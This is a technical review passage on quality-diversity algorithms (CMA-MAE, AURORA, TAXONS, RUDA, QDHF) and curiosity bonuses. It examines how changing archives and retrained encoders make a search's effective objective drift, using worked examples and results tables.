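CMA-ME beat MAP-Elites on the two-sums task in 2019 with a 500 by 500 grid, but lost to it here with a 100 by 100 grid. Each cell of the coarser grid is 25 times larger, so one good solution lowers the reward over 25 times as much of the descriptor space. Fontaine and Nikolaidis tested 25 resolutions and found that CMA-ME got worse as the grid got coarser, which they attribute to the archive changing too fast for CMA-ES to adapt. MAP-Elites got worse as the grid got finer, because it then had more elites to choose parents from.

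CMA-MAE performed about equally well at every archive resolution when α was adjusted to match. If each cell splits into four, each new cell receives about a quarter as many visits, so one visit should move the threshold as far as four did before. For r times as many cells, the new rate is 1 − (1 − α)^r, which is 0.0394 for α = 0.01 and r = 4.

The original CMA-MAE can't train large networks, because the covariance matrix for 10,000 weights has 100 million entries. In *Training Diverse High-Dimensional Controllers by Scaling Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing* (2023), Tjanaka, Fontaine and colleagues replaced the matrix with approximations that need less computation, and trained controllers for simulated walking robots. Their versions outperformed earlier QD methods based on evolution strategies, and on three of four tasks they matched or exceeded PGA-ME, a leading method that uses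 deep reinforcement learning. The result shows that gradual thresholds work for robot control. It doesn't show how much they contribute, because the methods differ in many respects besides how fast their targets move.

### Is it the slower speed that helps?

The results with flat fitness suggest that speed is only part of the explanation. If every solution scores C and the thresholds start at 0, the improvement available in a cell after n visits is

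C · (1 − α)ⁿ

With C = 100 and α = 0.01, a cell with 10 visits gives an improvement of 90.4, and one with 200 visits gives 13.4. The less visited cell always ranks higher, so CMA-MAE moves towards the cells it has visited least. Fontaine and Nikolaidis call this density descent and prove that it holds for every α strictly between 0 and 1.

But all such values of α then produce the same ranking. On a flat fitness function, α = 0.001 and α = 0.5 give the same effective objective at every moment, so the smaller value doesn't slow the shift. In the experiment, α = 0.1 did slightly better than the smaller values, presumably because fitness there does fall once a number exceeds its limit.

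CMA-ME fails on flat fitness because its target stops moving. A cell gives a reward only the first time it is filled, so an emitter surrounded by filled cells gets zero reward in every direction. In CMA-MAE, each visit lowers a cell's rank slightly but never reduces its reward to zero, so the search always has a direction to follow. Its target moves in smaller steps than CMA-ME's and keeps moving for longer.

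When fitness varies, α affects how long the search stays in a good region, but changing it from 0.001 to 0.1 made little difference on any task in the table. If speed were the main problem, results should improve more steadily as α falls.

Lee, Palaparthi and colleagues (2023), in *Density Descent for Diversity Optimization*, leave fitness out and apply density descent directly. Their algorithm stores a sample B of up to 10,000 behaviours. Each stored behaviour b adds a bump of width h to a density estimate,

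D(y) = (1 / (|B| · h)) · Σ K(‖y − b‖ / h)

where K sets the shape of the bump and |B| is the number of stored behaviours. CMA-ES then ranks candidates by how low the density is at their descriptor y. The sample represents all behaviours found so far, so newcomers enter it less and less often. After a million behaviours, a new one has a 1% chance of entering, and the target therefore slows down during the run.

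Lee and colleagues compare this estimate with the novelty score by working out how much any candidate's score can change when one stored behaviour changes. For novelty the limit is W/k, where W is the greatest distance between two behaviours. In a corridor of length 10 with k = 2, one new robot can change a score by up to 5. For the density estimate the limit is 1/(|B| · h), which is usually far smaller. They conclude that density suits optimisers like CMA-ES better.

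But these limits don't measure how much the ranking of candidates changes, and CMA-ES uses only the ranking. Measuring the corridor in centimetres instead of metres makes W/k 100 times larger without changing the ranking. Lee and colleagues prove that novelty and density rank candidates identically when k includes every stored behaviour and the bumps are triangular. In the corridor, with h = 10, the density is then 0.1 − ρ/100, where ρ is the novelty score. Every change in novelty is 100 times as large as the matching change in density, but CMA-ES would behave the same with either. A better reason to expect density to be steadier is that it averages over as many as 10,000 stored behaviours, while novelty in their experiments averaged over 100 neighbours.

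In ten runs per task, density descent covered more of the descriptor space than novelty search on all four tasks. It also covered more than CMA-MAE on three of them and about as much on the fourth, a maze. The novelty search in this comparison used CMA-ES instead of its usual genetic algorithm, so the result concerns an optimiser that is particularly sensitive to a changing score.

Lee and colleagues also varied the width of the bumps. Wider bumps make the density estimate more stable, but coverage peaked when their width was about 5% of the scale of the descriptor space. On three of the four tasks, coverage fell with wider bumps, because they blur the gaps that the search is supposed to find. Lee and colleagues attribute their algorithm's steady progress partly to slight changes in the estimate after every iteration, which keep the search from converging too soon. This explanation, too,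 implies that a target should keep moving in small steps.

### Giving the learner the visit counts

Reinforcement learning has a similar difficulty with exploration bonuses, which reward an agent for reaching states it has rarely visited. A common bonus is β/√N, where β is a constant and N is the number of times the agent has visited the state. With β = 1, the bonus is 0.5 when the count is 4 and 0.1 when it is 100. If the agent's only input is its current state, the reward for the same state seems to change with each visit. Standard learning methods are guaranteed to find a good policy only if the reward for a given state and action doesn't drift.

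Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, compare a moving target to a game that gives different rewards on odd and even turns. The rules seem to keep changing to a player who doesn't know the turn number. Their method, SOFE, adds the missing information to the agent's input. For a bonus based on counts, the agent receives its surroundings and the whole table of counts. The reward is a fixed function of this larger state, so a room with a count of 4 always gives 0.5. The current table and the agent's move determine the next table.

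Whether a reward is non-stationary therefore depends on what the learner receives as input. In the notation r(x; A, d), SOFE makes the record A, which would otherwise be hidden, part of what the agent observes. The agent may still head for one room now and another an hour later, but it can learn a single policy that covers both cases and accounts for how its own visits will lower later rewards. CMA-ES doesn't take the archive as input, so it has to relearn the shape of its sampling distribution whenever the archive makes a different region more rewarding.

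The drawback is a much larger set of states. In a maze of 32 by 32 squares, even a record of which squares the agent has visited could take up to 2¹⁰²⁴ forms, and the agent will meet almost none of them twice. Creus Castanyer and colleagues expect neural networks to be better at generalising across many states than at following a reward that changes.

In a test of whether trained agents use the counts, agents given a false table that marked every square but one as visited went straight to the remaining square. In mazes without a goal, agents with SOFE generally covered more ground than agents that received the same bonus but not the counts. In a maze whose goal was 75 correct moves away, agents without any bonus never reached it. Three of the learning algorithms came close to the best possible result only with SOFE. One of these had built-in memory and could in principle have kept the counts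 itself, but receiving them still helped.

The comparison with DeRL, an earlier method that trains separate policies for exploring and for doing the task, is less clear. Both methods played DeepSea, a game in which the agent descends a square grid and has to move right at every step to reach a goal worth 1 point. Creus Castanyer and colleagues used three learning algorithms and five grid sizes, and SOFE had the higher average in only 7 of the 15 combinations. Its best results came with one algorithm, DQN, on the larger grids:

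| Grid size | DeRL with DQN | SOFE with DQN |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 14 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 24 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| 30 | 0.10 | 0.42 |

SOFE's standard deviations were between 0.21 and 0.33, so some of these differences may be due to chance. With the other two algorithms, SOFE scored at most 0.13 on any grid of size 20 or more.

Counting visits doesn't work when the agent receives camera images, since it rarely sees exactly the same image twice. For such tasks, Creus Castanyer and colleagues used E3B, which compresses each image with an encoder, summarises the compressed images seen so far in a matrix, and gives a high bonus for images unlike those in the summary. In randomly generated mazes with varying graphics, agents reached the goal consistently only when they also received the matrix or its diagonal. Creus Castanyer and colleagues describe the matrix as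 the only part of this bonus that changes, but they also list E3B among the methods whose rewards drift because a learned model's weights change during training. While the encoder is still learning, the same image and matrix can yield different bonuses at different times, so adding the matrix to the input doesn't make the reward fully stationary.

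## What changes when the system learns its own behaviour descriptors?

When an algorithm learns its descriptor during the run, as AURORA does, a candidate's novelty score can rise or fall even if the archive's members stay the same. Some versions of MAP-Elites are an intermediate case, keeping the descriptor fixed but moving the boundaries between cells.

### Moving the cell boundaries

*Mapping Hearthstone Deck Spaces through MAP-Elites with Sliding Boundaries* (Fontaine, Lee and colleagues, 2019) uses MAP-Elites to design 30-card decks for the game Hearthstone. A deck's descriptor is the mean and variance of its cards' costs. Because decks cluster around certain values, cells of equal width would leave many decks competing for a few cells. The algorithm therefore places the boundaries at evenly spaced percentiles of all the decks found so far, and recalculates them after every 100 decks.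 The grid grows during the run from 2 by 2 cells to 20 by 20.

Suppose the cost axis has two cells, and the search has found decks with average costs of 2, 3, 4 and 5. The boundary lies between 3 and 4. A new deck with a cost of 3 and a fitness of 7 gets no reward, because the elite of the cheap cell has a fitness of 9. The search then finds three more decks, with costs of 2, 2.2 and 2.4, and the boundary drops below 3. The same deck would now compete in the expensive cell, and if the elite there has a fitness of 6, the reward is 1. Sliding boundaries can therefore raise a deck's reward from 0 to 1, which removes the guarantee that MAP-Elites never reverses a preference.

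The Hearthstone experiments found strong decks across a wide range of mana costs, but they didn't include a version with fixed boundaries, so they don't show what sliding the boundaries contributed.

Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret (2017), in *A comparison of illumination algorithms in unbounded spaces*, also move the boundaries, but they do so because the user may not know how far the behaviours will range. Their expansive version of MAP-Elites sets the outer edges of the grid at the most extreme behaviours found so far and keeps the number of cells constant. When it finds a more extreme behaviour, it widens every cell, empties the archive and adds all the solutions again. Suppose there are four cells between 0 and 4, with elites at 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. A new solution at 8 widens each cell to 2, so the four elites now fall into two cells, and each cell keeps only one. The archive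 shrinks from four solutions to three, which cannot happen in standard MAP-Elites.

The researchers compared the expansive versions with the originals on a maze, with 30 runs of 990 generations each. The boundaries stopped moving after about 100 generations, so this source of change was temporary. The expansive versions matched or beat the originals at reaching the goal in altered mazes. They also had better QD scores, but these are hard to interpret. Fitness was the distance to the goal, so a lower total was better. An archive could therefore improve its score by leaving cells empty, unless empty cells carried a penalty that the paper doesn't mention.

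In both methods the descriptor of a given solution never changes, so the shift in rewards is archive-driven, if we count the record of past discoveries that sets the boundaries as part of the archive. Moving the boundaries can stretch or squeeze an axis, but a deck with an average cost of 3 always lies between decks at 2 and 4. A learned descriptor can replace the axis with a different one.

### How AURORA updates its descriptor

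*Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation* (Grillotti and Cully, 2021) revises AURORA and tests it on new tasks. The sensory data can be, for example, a picture of where the robot ended up. The encoder is one half of an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses the data into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct the original from them. Training reduces the reconstruction error, so the numbers come to hold whatever most helps to reconstruct the data. Simpler techniques, such as principal component analysis, can replace the autoencoder.

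The algorithm repeats five steps:

1. It searches with the encoder fixed, storing offspring that are novel or fit enough.
2. It trains the encoder further on the sensory data of every solution in the archive.
3. It recomputes every descriptor in the archive with the new encoder.
4. It adjusts the distance threshold, which is how far a newcomer has to be from its nearest neighbour to count as new.
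5. It takes all the solutions out of the archive and tries to add them again. Some don't get back in, because they are now too close to a better solution.

Encoder updates become rarer as the run goes on. The default schedule updates the encoder at iterations 10, 30, 60, 100, 150 and so on, for a total of 54 updates in a run of 15,000 iterations. The last two are 540 iterations apart. The threshold changes more often. In the revised version it changes at every iteration, and the algorithm rebuilds the archive every ten iterations even if the encoder hasn't changed.

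The threshold has to adapt because the scale of a learned descriptor is arbitrary. Retraining might double all the distances without changing which behaviours are most alike, and a fixed threshold would then let in many more solutions. Grillotti and Cully therefore steer the threshold d_min by the size of the archive:

d_min ← d_min · (1 + K · (|A| − N))

Here |A| is the current number of solutions in the archive, N is the number the user wants, and K is a small constant. With N = 10,000 and their value of K = 0.000005, an archive of 12,000 solutions raises the threshold by 1% per iteration, and an archive of 8,000 lowers it by 1%.

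The 2019 version calculated the threshold from the largest distance between two descriptors and assumed that solutions fill a sphere evenly. For a task in which a robot arm hits a puck, the formula gives a threshold of about 0.24% of that distance if the descriptor has two numbers, but about 30% if it has ten. Very few solutions can enter the archive with a threshold that large, and on this task the archive stayed almost empty whenever the descriptor had more than four numbers.

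A candidate's chance of entering AURORA's archive can change because of new solutions, a new threshold or a new encoder. New solutions and thresholds can also change it when a person designs the descriptor. Dominated Novelty Search has no threshold or grid to readjust. *The MAP-Elites Grid is Dead. Long Live Dominated Novelty Search!* (2025), a summary by the method's creators, promotes it for learned descriptors that change during the search.

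### Starting the encoder again or training it further

AURORA never resets its encoder, so each update builds on the previous one. Grillotti and Cully report that DeLeNoX (2013), which designs spaceships for arcade games, instead retrains its autoencoder from scratch each time. *Transforming Exploratory Creativity with DeLeNoX* (Liapis, Martínez and colleagues, 2021) describes the system as creating artifacts according to its "own evolving interestingness criterion". In each round, novelty search runs 100 times for 50 generations, starting each run with an empty archive, and the system collects the ten most novel ships from each run. The autoencoder then learns 64 features from images of these 1,000 ships, and the next round uses those features to measure the distance between ships. An old design can therefore become novel again both because the features have changed and because the system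 has no record of it.

Liapis and colleagues also ran a static version that kept the first set of features for all six rounds. Those features came from simple V-shaped ships and mostly detected diagonal edges. The networks that draw the ships grew larger from round to round in both versions, but the static version kept producing much simpler shapes, while the retrained version moved on to curves and spikes. This comparison rests on sample images from one sequence of rounds per version. Both versions emptied their archives every round, so the comparison is still fairly direct evidence that retraining changes what the search finds.

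*Open-Ended Evolution for Minecraft Building Generation* (2022) also retrains its encoder from scratch between rounds. It treats the retraining as critical for open-endedness because the new weights "shift the boundaries of the search space".

*Unsupervised Learning and Exploration of Reachable Outcome Space* (Paolo, Laflaquière and colleagues, 2019) introduced TAXONS, which, like AURORA, trains a single autoencoder throughout the search. Every 30 iterations, TAXONS trains the autoencoder on the 3,000 final camera images from those iterations and then recomputes the stored descriptors. It adds five solutions to the archive per iteration and removes none, so only retraining can raise a candidate's novelty against this archive. In half of the iterations, chosen at random, TAXONS selects for surprise instead of novelty. Surprise is the autoencoder's reconstruction error, which tends to be large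 for images unlike its training images. This reward changes too, because the error for a given image usually drops as the autoencoder learns to reconstruct similar ones.

Training one encoder without a reset doesn't guarantee that it goes on measuring the same thing. Paolo and colleagues tested TAXONS in a maze, on a four-legged robot called Ant, and on a robot arm that pushes a cube. They measured how much of the floor or table the final positions covered, and compared it with novelty search that had those positions as its descriptor:

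| Task | TAXONS | Novelty search with positions |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 66.0% | 73.0% |
| Ant | 41.6% | 55.9% |
| Arm | 39.2% | 63.9% |

On the Ant task, TAXONS did significantly worse without its surprise measure. Paolo and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder first learned to reconstruct the robot's large body but not its legs, so novelty meant ending up in a new place. Once it could reconstruct the body well, it began to learn the legs, and the search began to collect new leg arrangements instead of new positions. If they are right, the effective objective moved from one feature of behaviour to another while the formula for novelty stayed the same. They present this as a hypothesis and didn't measure what the encoder recorded at each stage.

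### An encoder that changes its mind about what matters

A small example separates the encoder's effect from the archive's. Suppose each behaviour's sensory data are two numbers, u and v, and the encoder must reduce them to one. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the data vary most. Early in the run, the archive holds behaviours at (−3, 0), (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (3, 0). They vary only in u, so u becomes the descriptor. The distance threshold is 1.

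While u is the descriptor, differences in v don't affect novelty. A fitter solution at (−3, 6) would replace the one at (−3, 0), because the two have the same descriptor. Suppose fitter solutions replace all four members this way, leaving the archive with (−3, 6), (−1, −6), (1, −6) and (3, 6). Neighbours are still 2 apart in u, so all four stay in the archive.

The algorithm then retrains the encoder. Both coordinates have mean zero. The variance of u is (9 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4 = 5, the variance of v is 36, and the two are uncorrelated, since −18 + 6 − 6 + 18 = 0. The new principal component is therefore v, which places two of the behaviours at 6 and the other two at −6. When the algorithm rebuilds the archive with a threshold of 1, it keeps one solution from each pair and discards the other two, although all four were distinct before the retraining.

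The table gives the distance from two candidates to the nearest archive member before and after retraining.

| Candidate | Descriptor u | Descriptor v |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 6 |
| (5, 6) | 2 | 0 |

The candidate at (5, 6) ranks first under u and last under v. The score of the candidate at (0, 0) rises from 1 to 6, which can't happen when the descriptor is fixed and the archive only grows. The distance is already 6 while all four members are still present, so the rebuild didn't cause the rise.

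The rebuild itself can also raise scores. With k = 2, a behaviour at (0, 5) scores 1 under u, and retraining leaves the score at 1 because both members at v = 6 are 1 away. Once the rebuild discards one of them, the second-nearest neighbour is 11 away and the score rises to 6. The immediate cause is the loss of an archive member, but the algorithm discarded that member only because the encoder had changed.

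The set-level score has also changed. Suppose the four solutions, in the order listed, have fitness 5, 4, 2 and 3, and each cell is one unit wide. Under u they fill four cells, for a QD score of 14. Under v they fill only two, whose best solutions have fitness 5 and 4, so the score is 9. The gains recorded when the solutions entered the archive still total 14, so they no longer add up to the final QD score.

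The new score can also reverse the order of two collections. For example, suppose one collection has solutions at (−3, 6) and (3, 6), another has solutions at (0, −6) and (0, 6), and all the solutions are equally fit. The first collection fills two cells under u and one under v, while the second fills one under u and two under v. A set-level objective such as the QD score therefore explains the changing rewards only between encoder updates.

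The switch is so abrupt because the encoder keeps only one of the two principal components. If it kept both, retraining would at most rotate the space, and no distance would change. Retraining can replace the information a descriptor records with information it previously left out, and a short descriptor of rich sensor data leaves out a great deal. An autoencoder can also stretch and fold the space, so distances may change even if it keeps all the relevant information.

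### What the AURORA experiments found

Grillotti and Cully tested AURORA on three simulated tasks with 20 replications each. In the first, a wheeled robot moves through a maze, and the sensory data are a colour picture of the maze from above. In the second, a six-legged robot walks for three seconds. The data are again a picture from above, and fitness is higher when the robot's final direction is closer to that of a circular path. In the third, the puck task, the data are 50 successive positions and the fitness rewards saving energy. The encoder usually compressed these data into ten numbers.

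The researchers compared the methods by how much of a 40 by 40 grid their final positions covered. AURORA had no access to this grid. Its coverage was close to that of the main baseline, the same algorithm with the final position as its descriptor, on all three tasks. Novelty search with the same hand-made descriptor covered substantially more than either on the walking task (p < 2 × 10⁻⁶).

Researchers usually compare methods that have different descriptors by sorting their results into a fixed grid. Chalumeau, Boige and colleagues (2022) do this for all their methods in *Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery*, and the grid's descriptors may differ from those the methods use internally. Such a grid shows how well the search did by an outside standard, but not what the search was rewarding along the way, since two very different sequences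 of effective objectives could fill the same cells.

AURORA also produced variety that the hand-made descriptor doesn't reward. On the walking task, the researchers sorted the robots' final forward and sideways tilt into a 16 × 16 grid. AURORA filled more cells than the baseline when its descriptor had more than two numbers (p < 2 × 10⁻³), and in some replications the robot learned to roll onto its back. On the puck task, AURORA found more varied paths to the same final position (p < 2 × 10⁻⁶). However, its best solutions for each final position were less fit than the baseline's, perhaps because the search was spread across many paths. These results show that a learned descriptor rewards different things from a hand-made one, but not that its rewards changed during the run.

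In the maze experiment, AURORA's learned space became tangled when the descriptor had only two numbers, so robots that had stopped close together could have descriptors far apart. Grillotti and Cully then trained a new encoder from scratch on the same final archive, and its space matched the maze better. They conclude that it is hard to keep the space orderly when the encoder is trained step by step while the search explores the maze unevenly. Since the archive was the same, the difference came from how the encoders were trained. What counts as novel in AURORA may therefore depend on the order of earlier discoveries as well as on the archive's current contents. The evidence is thin, because the paper shows one example and a new encoder also starts from different random weights.

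Another result suggests that selection can damage the encoder. AURORA normally picks parents uniformly, but one version favoured solutions with high surprise, meaning those whose behaviour the autoencoder reconstructs badly. On the walking task, this version's coverage dropped significantly after 5,000 iterations (p < 0.04 at iteration 15,000). Grillotti and Cully suspect a feedback loop in which the archive fills with outliers, the autoencoder trains on them, and its descriptors get worse. A fixed descriptor can't degrade this way because it doesn't depend on what the search finds.

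The timing of the updates matters too. When the first update came later than iteration 100 and the gaps between updates grew in proportion, coverage on the walking task fell significantly (p < 0.02). A first update at iteration 100 already leaves only 16 updates in the run instead of 54. The paper's explanation is that the archive may change almost completely between rare updates, so each update changes the descriptors greatly and makes the search unstable. CMA-MAE likewise did better with a target that moved in small steps. But an encoder updated less often is also out of date for longer, and the experiment can't separate this effect from that of larger descriptor changes, because the researchers didn't measure how much the descriptors changed at each update.

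None of these experiments compared AURORA with a version that stopped retraining partway through the run. Paolo and colleagues did test an untrained autoencoder with random weights. It worked well in the maze and moderately well on the other two tasks, but TAXONS did better overall. This shows that training the encoder helps, but not whether the encoder has to keep changing during the search or could learn once and then stay fixed.

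### Is filling the learned space a fixed objective?

In Grillotti and Cully's description of AURORA, each search phase fills the space of learned descriptors, and each encoder update then gives the next phase a refined space to fill. On this reading, the objective hardly drifts, because it is always to fill whatever space the encoder has learned.

Retraining the descriptors doesn't change the formal objective, because it changes only an input to the rule. But candidates can't be ranked by how well they fill the space until the space is specified. In the example, (5, 6) ranked ahead of (0, 0) before the update and behind it afterwards under the same instruction, so the effective objective changed.

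The word "refined" suggests a better defence. There may be one correct description of what the robot can do, with each update bringing the encoder closer to it. The early rankings would then be errors that later encoders correct, while the objective stays the same. If so, the changes should get smaller over a run, and separate runs should end up with similar measures of which behaviours are alike.

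There are reasons to doubt this in general. The encoder learns from an archive that depends on earlier encoders, so its data don't come from a fixed source. In the example, the solutions spread out in v only because the first encoder ignored it. In the maze, continued training and fresh training on the same archive led to different spaces. If Paolo and colleagues are right about the Ant, the later encoder probably reconstructed the images better but was a worse guide to the robot's position. Lower reconstruction error needn't bring an encoder closer to the features people care about.

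AURORA's two phases improve different scores. The search phase raises diversity and quality under the current encoder, while the training phase lowers reconstruction error on the current archive. An encoder update can therefore undo gains from the search, as it did when the QD score fell from 14 to 9, and nothing in the algorithm guarantees that the alternation will settle. The clustering method k-means, by contrast, has to settle because its two steps share a score. It alternates between assigning points to the nearest centre and moving each centre to the average of its points, and neither step can increase the total squared distance between points and their centres.

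Liapis and colleagues connect DeLeNoX with a candidate for such a score, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theory of curiosity. In that theory, an agent is interested in whatever helps it learn to compress its observations better. Its interests change as it learns, but its goal of improving compression stays the same. They see DeLeNoX as an implementation of this idea, with two differences. Schmidhuber's agent keeps all its observations and retrains on the whole history, whereas DeLeNoX discards its earlier archives. The second difference is that novelty search looks for the ship most unlike the others, not the one expected to improve compression most. They argue that this difference disappears if a more diverse set of ships always helps the autoencoder more. That may hold for spaceships, but AURORA's trouble with surprise suggests that it isn't generally true, since behaviours that are hard to compress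 may have made AURORA's encoder worse.

### A direct test with a fixed panel

Researchers could measure the drift by scoring the same behaviours again after every encoder update. Before the run, they would choose a panel of several hundred behaviours spread over a hand-made grid, and store the sensory data. The panel would never enter the archive or the encoder's training data. At each update they would calculate the novelty of every panel member three times:

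- with the old encoder and the old archive
- with the new encoder and the same archive members
- with the new encoder and the rebuilt archive.

The difference between the first two sets of scores is the direct effect of descriptor change, and the difference between the last two is the effect of the rebuild. The encoder is fixed between updates, so any change in the panel's scores during that time comes from changes in the archive.

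The comparison should use the order of the scores, since retraining can change the scale of all distances at once. A rank correlation of 1 means that the two orders are the same, and a value near 0 means that they are unrelated. Some reordering may be noise from training. To estimate this noise, the researchers could train two copies of the old encoder on the same archive, each with the data in a different random order, and measure how much their rankings disagree. A real shift would have to reorder the scores more than this noise does.

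No published study appears to have done this for individual behaviours, but Liapis and colleagues came close. They kept each round's set of 1,000 spaceships and measured its diversity, the average distance between all pairs of ships in the set, using the features from every round. This calculation uses no archive, so if two sets swap places in the diversity ranking when the features change, the encoder alone is responsible.

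The ranking of the sets of ships did change with the features used to score them. Each set of features usually gave its highest score to the ships of the following round, which the search had evolved using those features. For instance, the initial features rated the ships of the first round as the most diverse. This pattern did not hold in the last three rounds, possibly because the ships had become too complex for 64 features to capture. The changes in ranking are the clearest evidence that retraining changes a set-level score, although an average over a whole set can't show how the ranking of individual ships changed.

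Liapis and colleagues also found that the features from the third and sixth rounds gave high scores to most sets, including those from the static version. They concluded that later features were more general. The comparison is weaker evidence because it uses raw distances from different encoders. An encoder whose outputs vary over a wider range will give larger distances even if it detects nothing new.

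Other evidence suggests that an encoder can stop changing early. *Hierarchically Organized Latent Modules for Exploratory Search in Morphogenetic Systems* (2020) studies a system that explores patterns produced by a simulated world and retrains its encoder after every 100 patterns. The paper compares the encoder at different stages using linear centred kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two encoders arrange the same items, ignoring rotation and overall scale. The features of a single large encoder stopped changing after two training stages, or 200 patterns. An earlier paper on the same approach, *Progressive growing of self-organized hierarchical representations for exploration* (2020), also found that further training on new patterns did not significantly change the type of diversity the encoder recorded.

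That differs from the Ant, where Paolo and colleagues suspect the encoder learned the body first and then the legs. Both accounts may be true of their own systems, since the encoders, data and training schedules differ. An encoder that settles early would remove most of the descriptor change, but it might also miss new kinds of behaviour that the search finds later. The alignment measure also gives most weight to the directions in which the items differ most. Novelty depends on the nearest neighbours, and their order can change while the overall arrangement stays almost the same, so a high alignment doesn't rule out reordering that a fixed panel would reveal.

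## Can the meaning of "different" be held fixed?

A search for novelty has to update its record of the past, but it doesn't have to keep retraining its encoder. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, drew this distinction for curiosity rewards in reinforcement learning. In their experiments, an agent earns a reward when it fails to predict what will happen next. An encoder φ compresses each camera image, a second network f predicts the next compressed image from the current image x and the action a, and the reward is the squared error of the prediction:

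r = ‖f(x, a) − φ(x′)‖²

Here x′ is the next image. The reward for the same event can change because f gets better at predicting familiar events. Burda and colleagues consider this unavoidable, since anything new becomes old with time. The reward can also change because training alters φ, and they advise minimizing these changes. The predictor f corresponds to the archive, since it carries the record of past experience, and the encoder φ corresponds to the descriptor.

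### Random features that never change

The simplest way to keep φ fixed is to give it random weights and never train it. Burda and colleagues compared such random features with raw images and with two encoders that kept learning. One was an autoencoder, and the other was an inverse dynamics encoder, which learns to infer the agent's action from two successive images.

"Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning" trained agents on 48 Atari games with curiosity as the only reward, and used the game score only to evaluate them. Agents with random features beat a randomly acting agent in 70% of the games, and agents with inverse dynamics features did so in 75%. Inverse dynamics features beat random features in 55% of the games, or about 26 of 48, which is hardly distinguishable from a tie. Raw images did badly everywhere, although they are just as stable as random features, so stability alone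 is not enough.

The encoder that kept learning had a clearer advantage in new surroundings. Agents practised on the first level of Super Mario Bros. and then continued on another level, with only curiosity as a reward on both. Both kinds of features helped when the new level had similar colours, but only the inverse dynamics features helped on a level set at night. The results are averages of three runs, and Burda and colleagues call for more analysis before generalising from them.

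One compromise is to train the encoder first and then freeze it. The training images should cover the whole game, but an agent that acts at random collects them mostly near its starting point.

Later work has not settled on either approach. *Fixed β-VAE Encoding for Curious Exploration in Complex 3D Environments* (2021) combined curiosity with a fixed autoencoder. *CIG* (2026) compares its reward with several established ones, including one that relies on a fixed network, as BR-NS does, and E3B, which uses a learned inverse dynamics encoder.

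*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) also distinguishes lifelong bonuses, which compare a state with all of the agent's experience, from episodic bonuses, which start afresh in every episode. Under an episodic bonus, a familiar room becomes novel again each episode. Freezing the encoder doesn't prevent this, because the change comes from resetting the record.

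### Tying the measure to a task

Grillotti and Cully (2022), in *Relevance-guided Unsupervised Discovery of Abilities with Quality-Diversity Algorithms*, didn't freeze the encoder but tied the measure of difference to a task. Their method, RUDA, extends AURORA. Every ten iterations, a program tries to solve the task with the solutions in the archive. If the task is to walk forward quickly, for instance, it picks the ten robots that got furthest. RUDA stores these useful solutions in a buffer of up to 200, where new entries eventually replace old ones. It then measures the distance from a candidate x to an archive member y as

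‖d(x) − d(y)‖ / (mean distance from x to its 15 nearest neighbours in the buffer)

Suppose a candidate is 3 units from the nearest archive member. RUDA scales this gap to 2 if the candidate's mean distance to the useful solutions is 1.5, and to 0.5 if the mean distance is 6. With an entry threshold of 1, the candidate would enter the archive as a new behaviour only in the first case, so the archive becomes denser around behaviours that help with the task.

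Dividing one distance by another also makes the measure independent of the encoder's scale. But retraining can still change which behaviours are close together, and the buffer changes as the robots improve, so only the task stays fixed.

Grillotti and Cully tested RUDA on a simulated six-legged robot, with ten runs per method. In the forward-walking task, robots in RUDA's archive walked further on average than those in AURORA's (p < 0.002), even though AURORA used distance as its fitness and RUDA had no fitness function. RUDA also beat a version that kept its buffer but replaced the encoder with a fixed descriptor, the averages of 18 streams of sensor data (p < 0.005). The learned descriptor had ten numbers instead of 18, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retraining, but it doesn't support the idea that freezing the descriptor helps.

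Focusing the search on a task reduced variety somewhat. RUDA's archive covered fewer combinations of how long each leg touched the ground than AURORA's did (p < 0.01), but it covered more among robots that walked at least 1.4 metres (p < 0.002).

### Fitting the measure to human judgements

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, ran a comparison that the original AURORA experiments lacked. They tested AURORA with an encoder trained in advance and with one retrained during the run. They also introduced QDHF, which learns its descriptor from judgements of similarity. A person looks at three solutions and decides which of two is more like the first. QDHF then adjusts a projection, which turns each solution's features into a short vector z, to reduce

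loss = max(0, m + D(z₁, z₂) − D(z₁, z₃))

where D is distance, m is a margin, and solution 2 is the one the person found more similar to solution 1. With m = 1 and distances of 2 and 5, the loss is zero and nothing changes. With distances of 4 and 3, the projection contradicts the person and the loss is 2, so training moves solution 2 closer and solution 3 further away.

QDHF fits the projection at the start of the run and again 10%, 25% and 50% of the way through, each time with a quarter of the available judgements. The later judgements are about solutions from the current archive. After the last fit, the descriptor stays fixed for the rest of the run. In a simpler version, all the judgements are about random solutions, and the projection stays fixed from the start.

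The table shows mean QD scores on a grid of true positions, over 20 runs for a robot arm and 10 for a maze. "All found" counts every solution the search ever produced. The AURORA figures are for the versions with an autoencoder, and the last row is for MAP-Elites using the true position as its descriptor.

| Method | Arm, all found | Arm, final archive | Maze, all found | Maze, final archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
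| AURORA, trained in advance | 38.5 | 14.3 | 35.9 | 22.3 |
| AURORA, retrained | 53.0 | 17.6 | 40.0 | 19.4 |
| QDHF, fitted once | 54.5 | 31.8 | 35.6 | 23.7 |
| QDHF, refitted | 72.5 | 56.4 | 42.0 | 22.5 |
| True position | 74.8 | 74.8 | 42.7 | 42.7 |

Updating the descriptor helped both methods find more on both tasks. On the maze, however, the final archives were slightly worse with updates than without. The search found good solutions at more positions, but its last descriptor distinguished fewer of them. For QDHF, the difference between the final archives is about one standard deviation, so it may be due to chance.

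Ding and colleagues conclude that the descriptor needs refining as better solutions appear. But the two versions of QDHF also learned from different examples, since only the refitted one received judgements about good solutions. A descriptor fitted once to such judgements and then frozen might have done equally well. The result is evidence against freezing a descriptor too early, but gives little evidence about whether it should keep changing.

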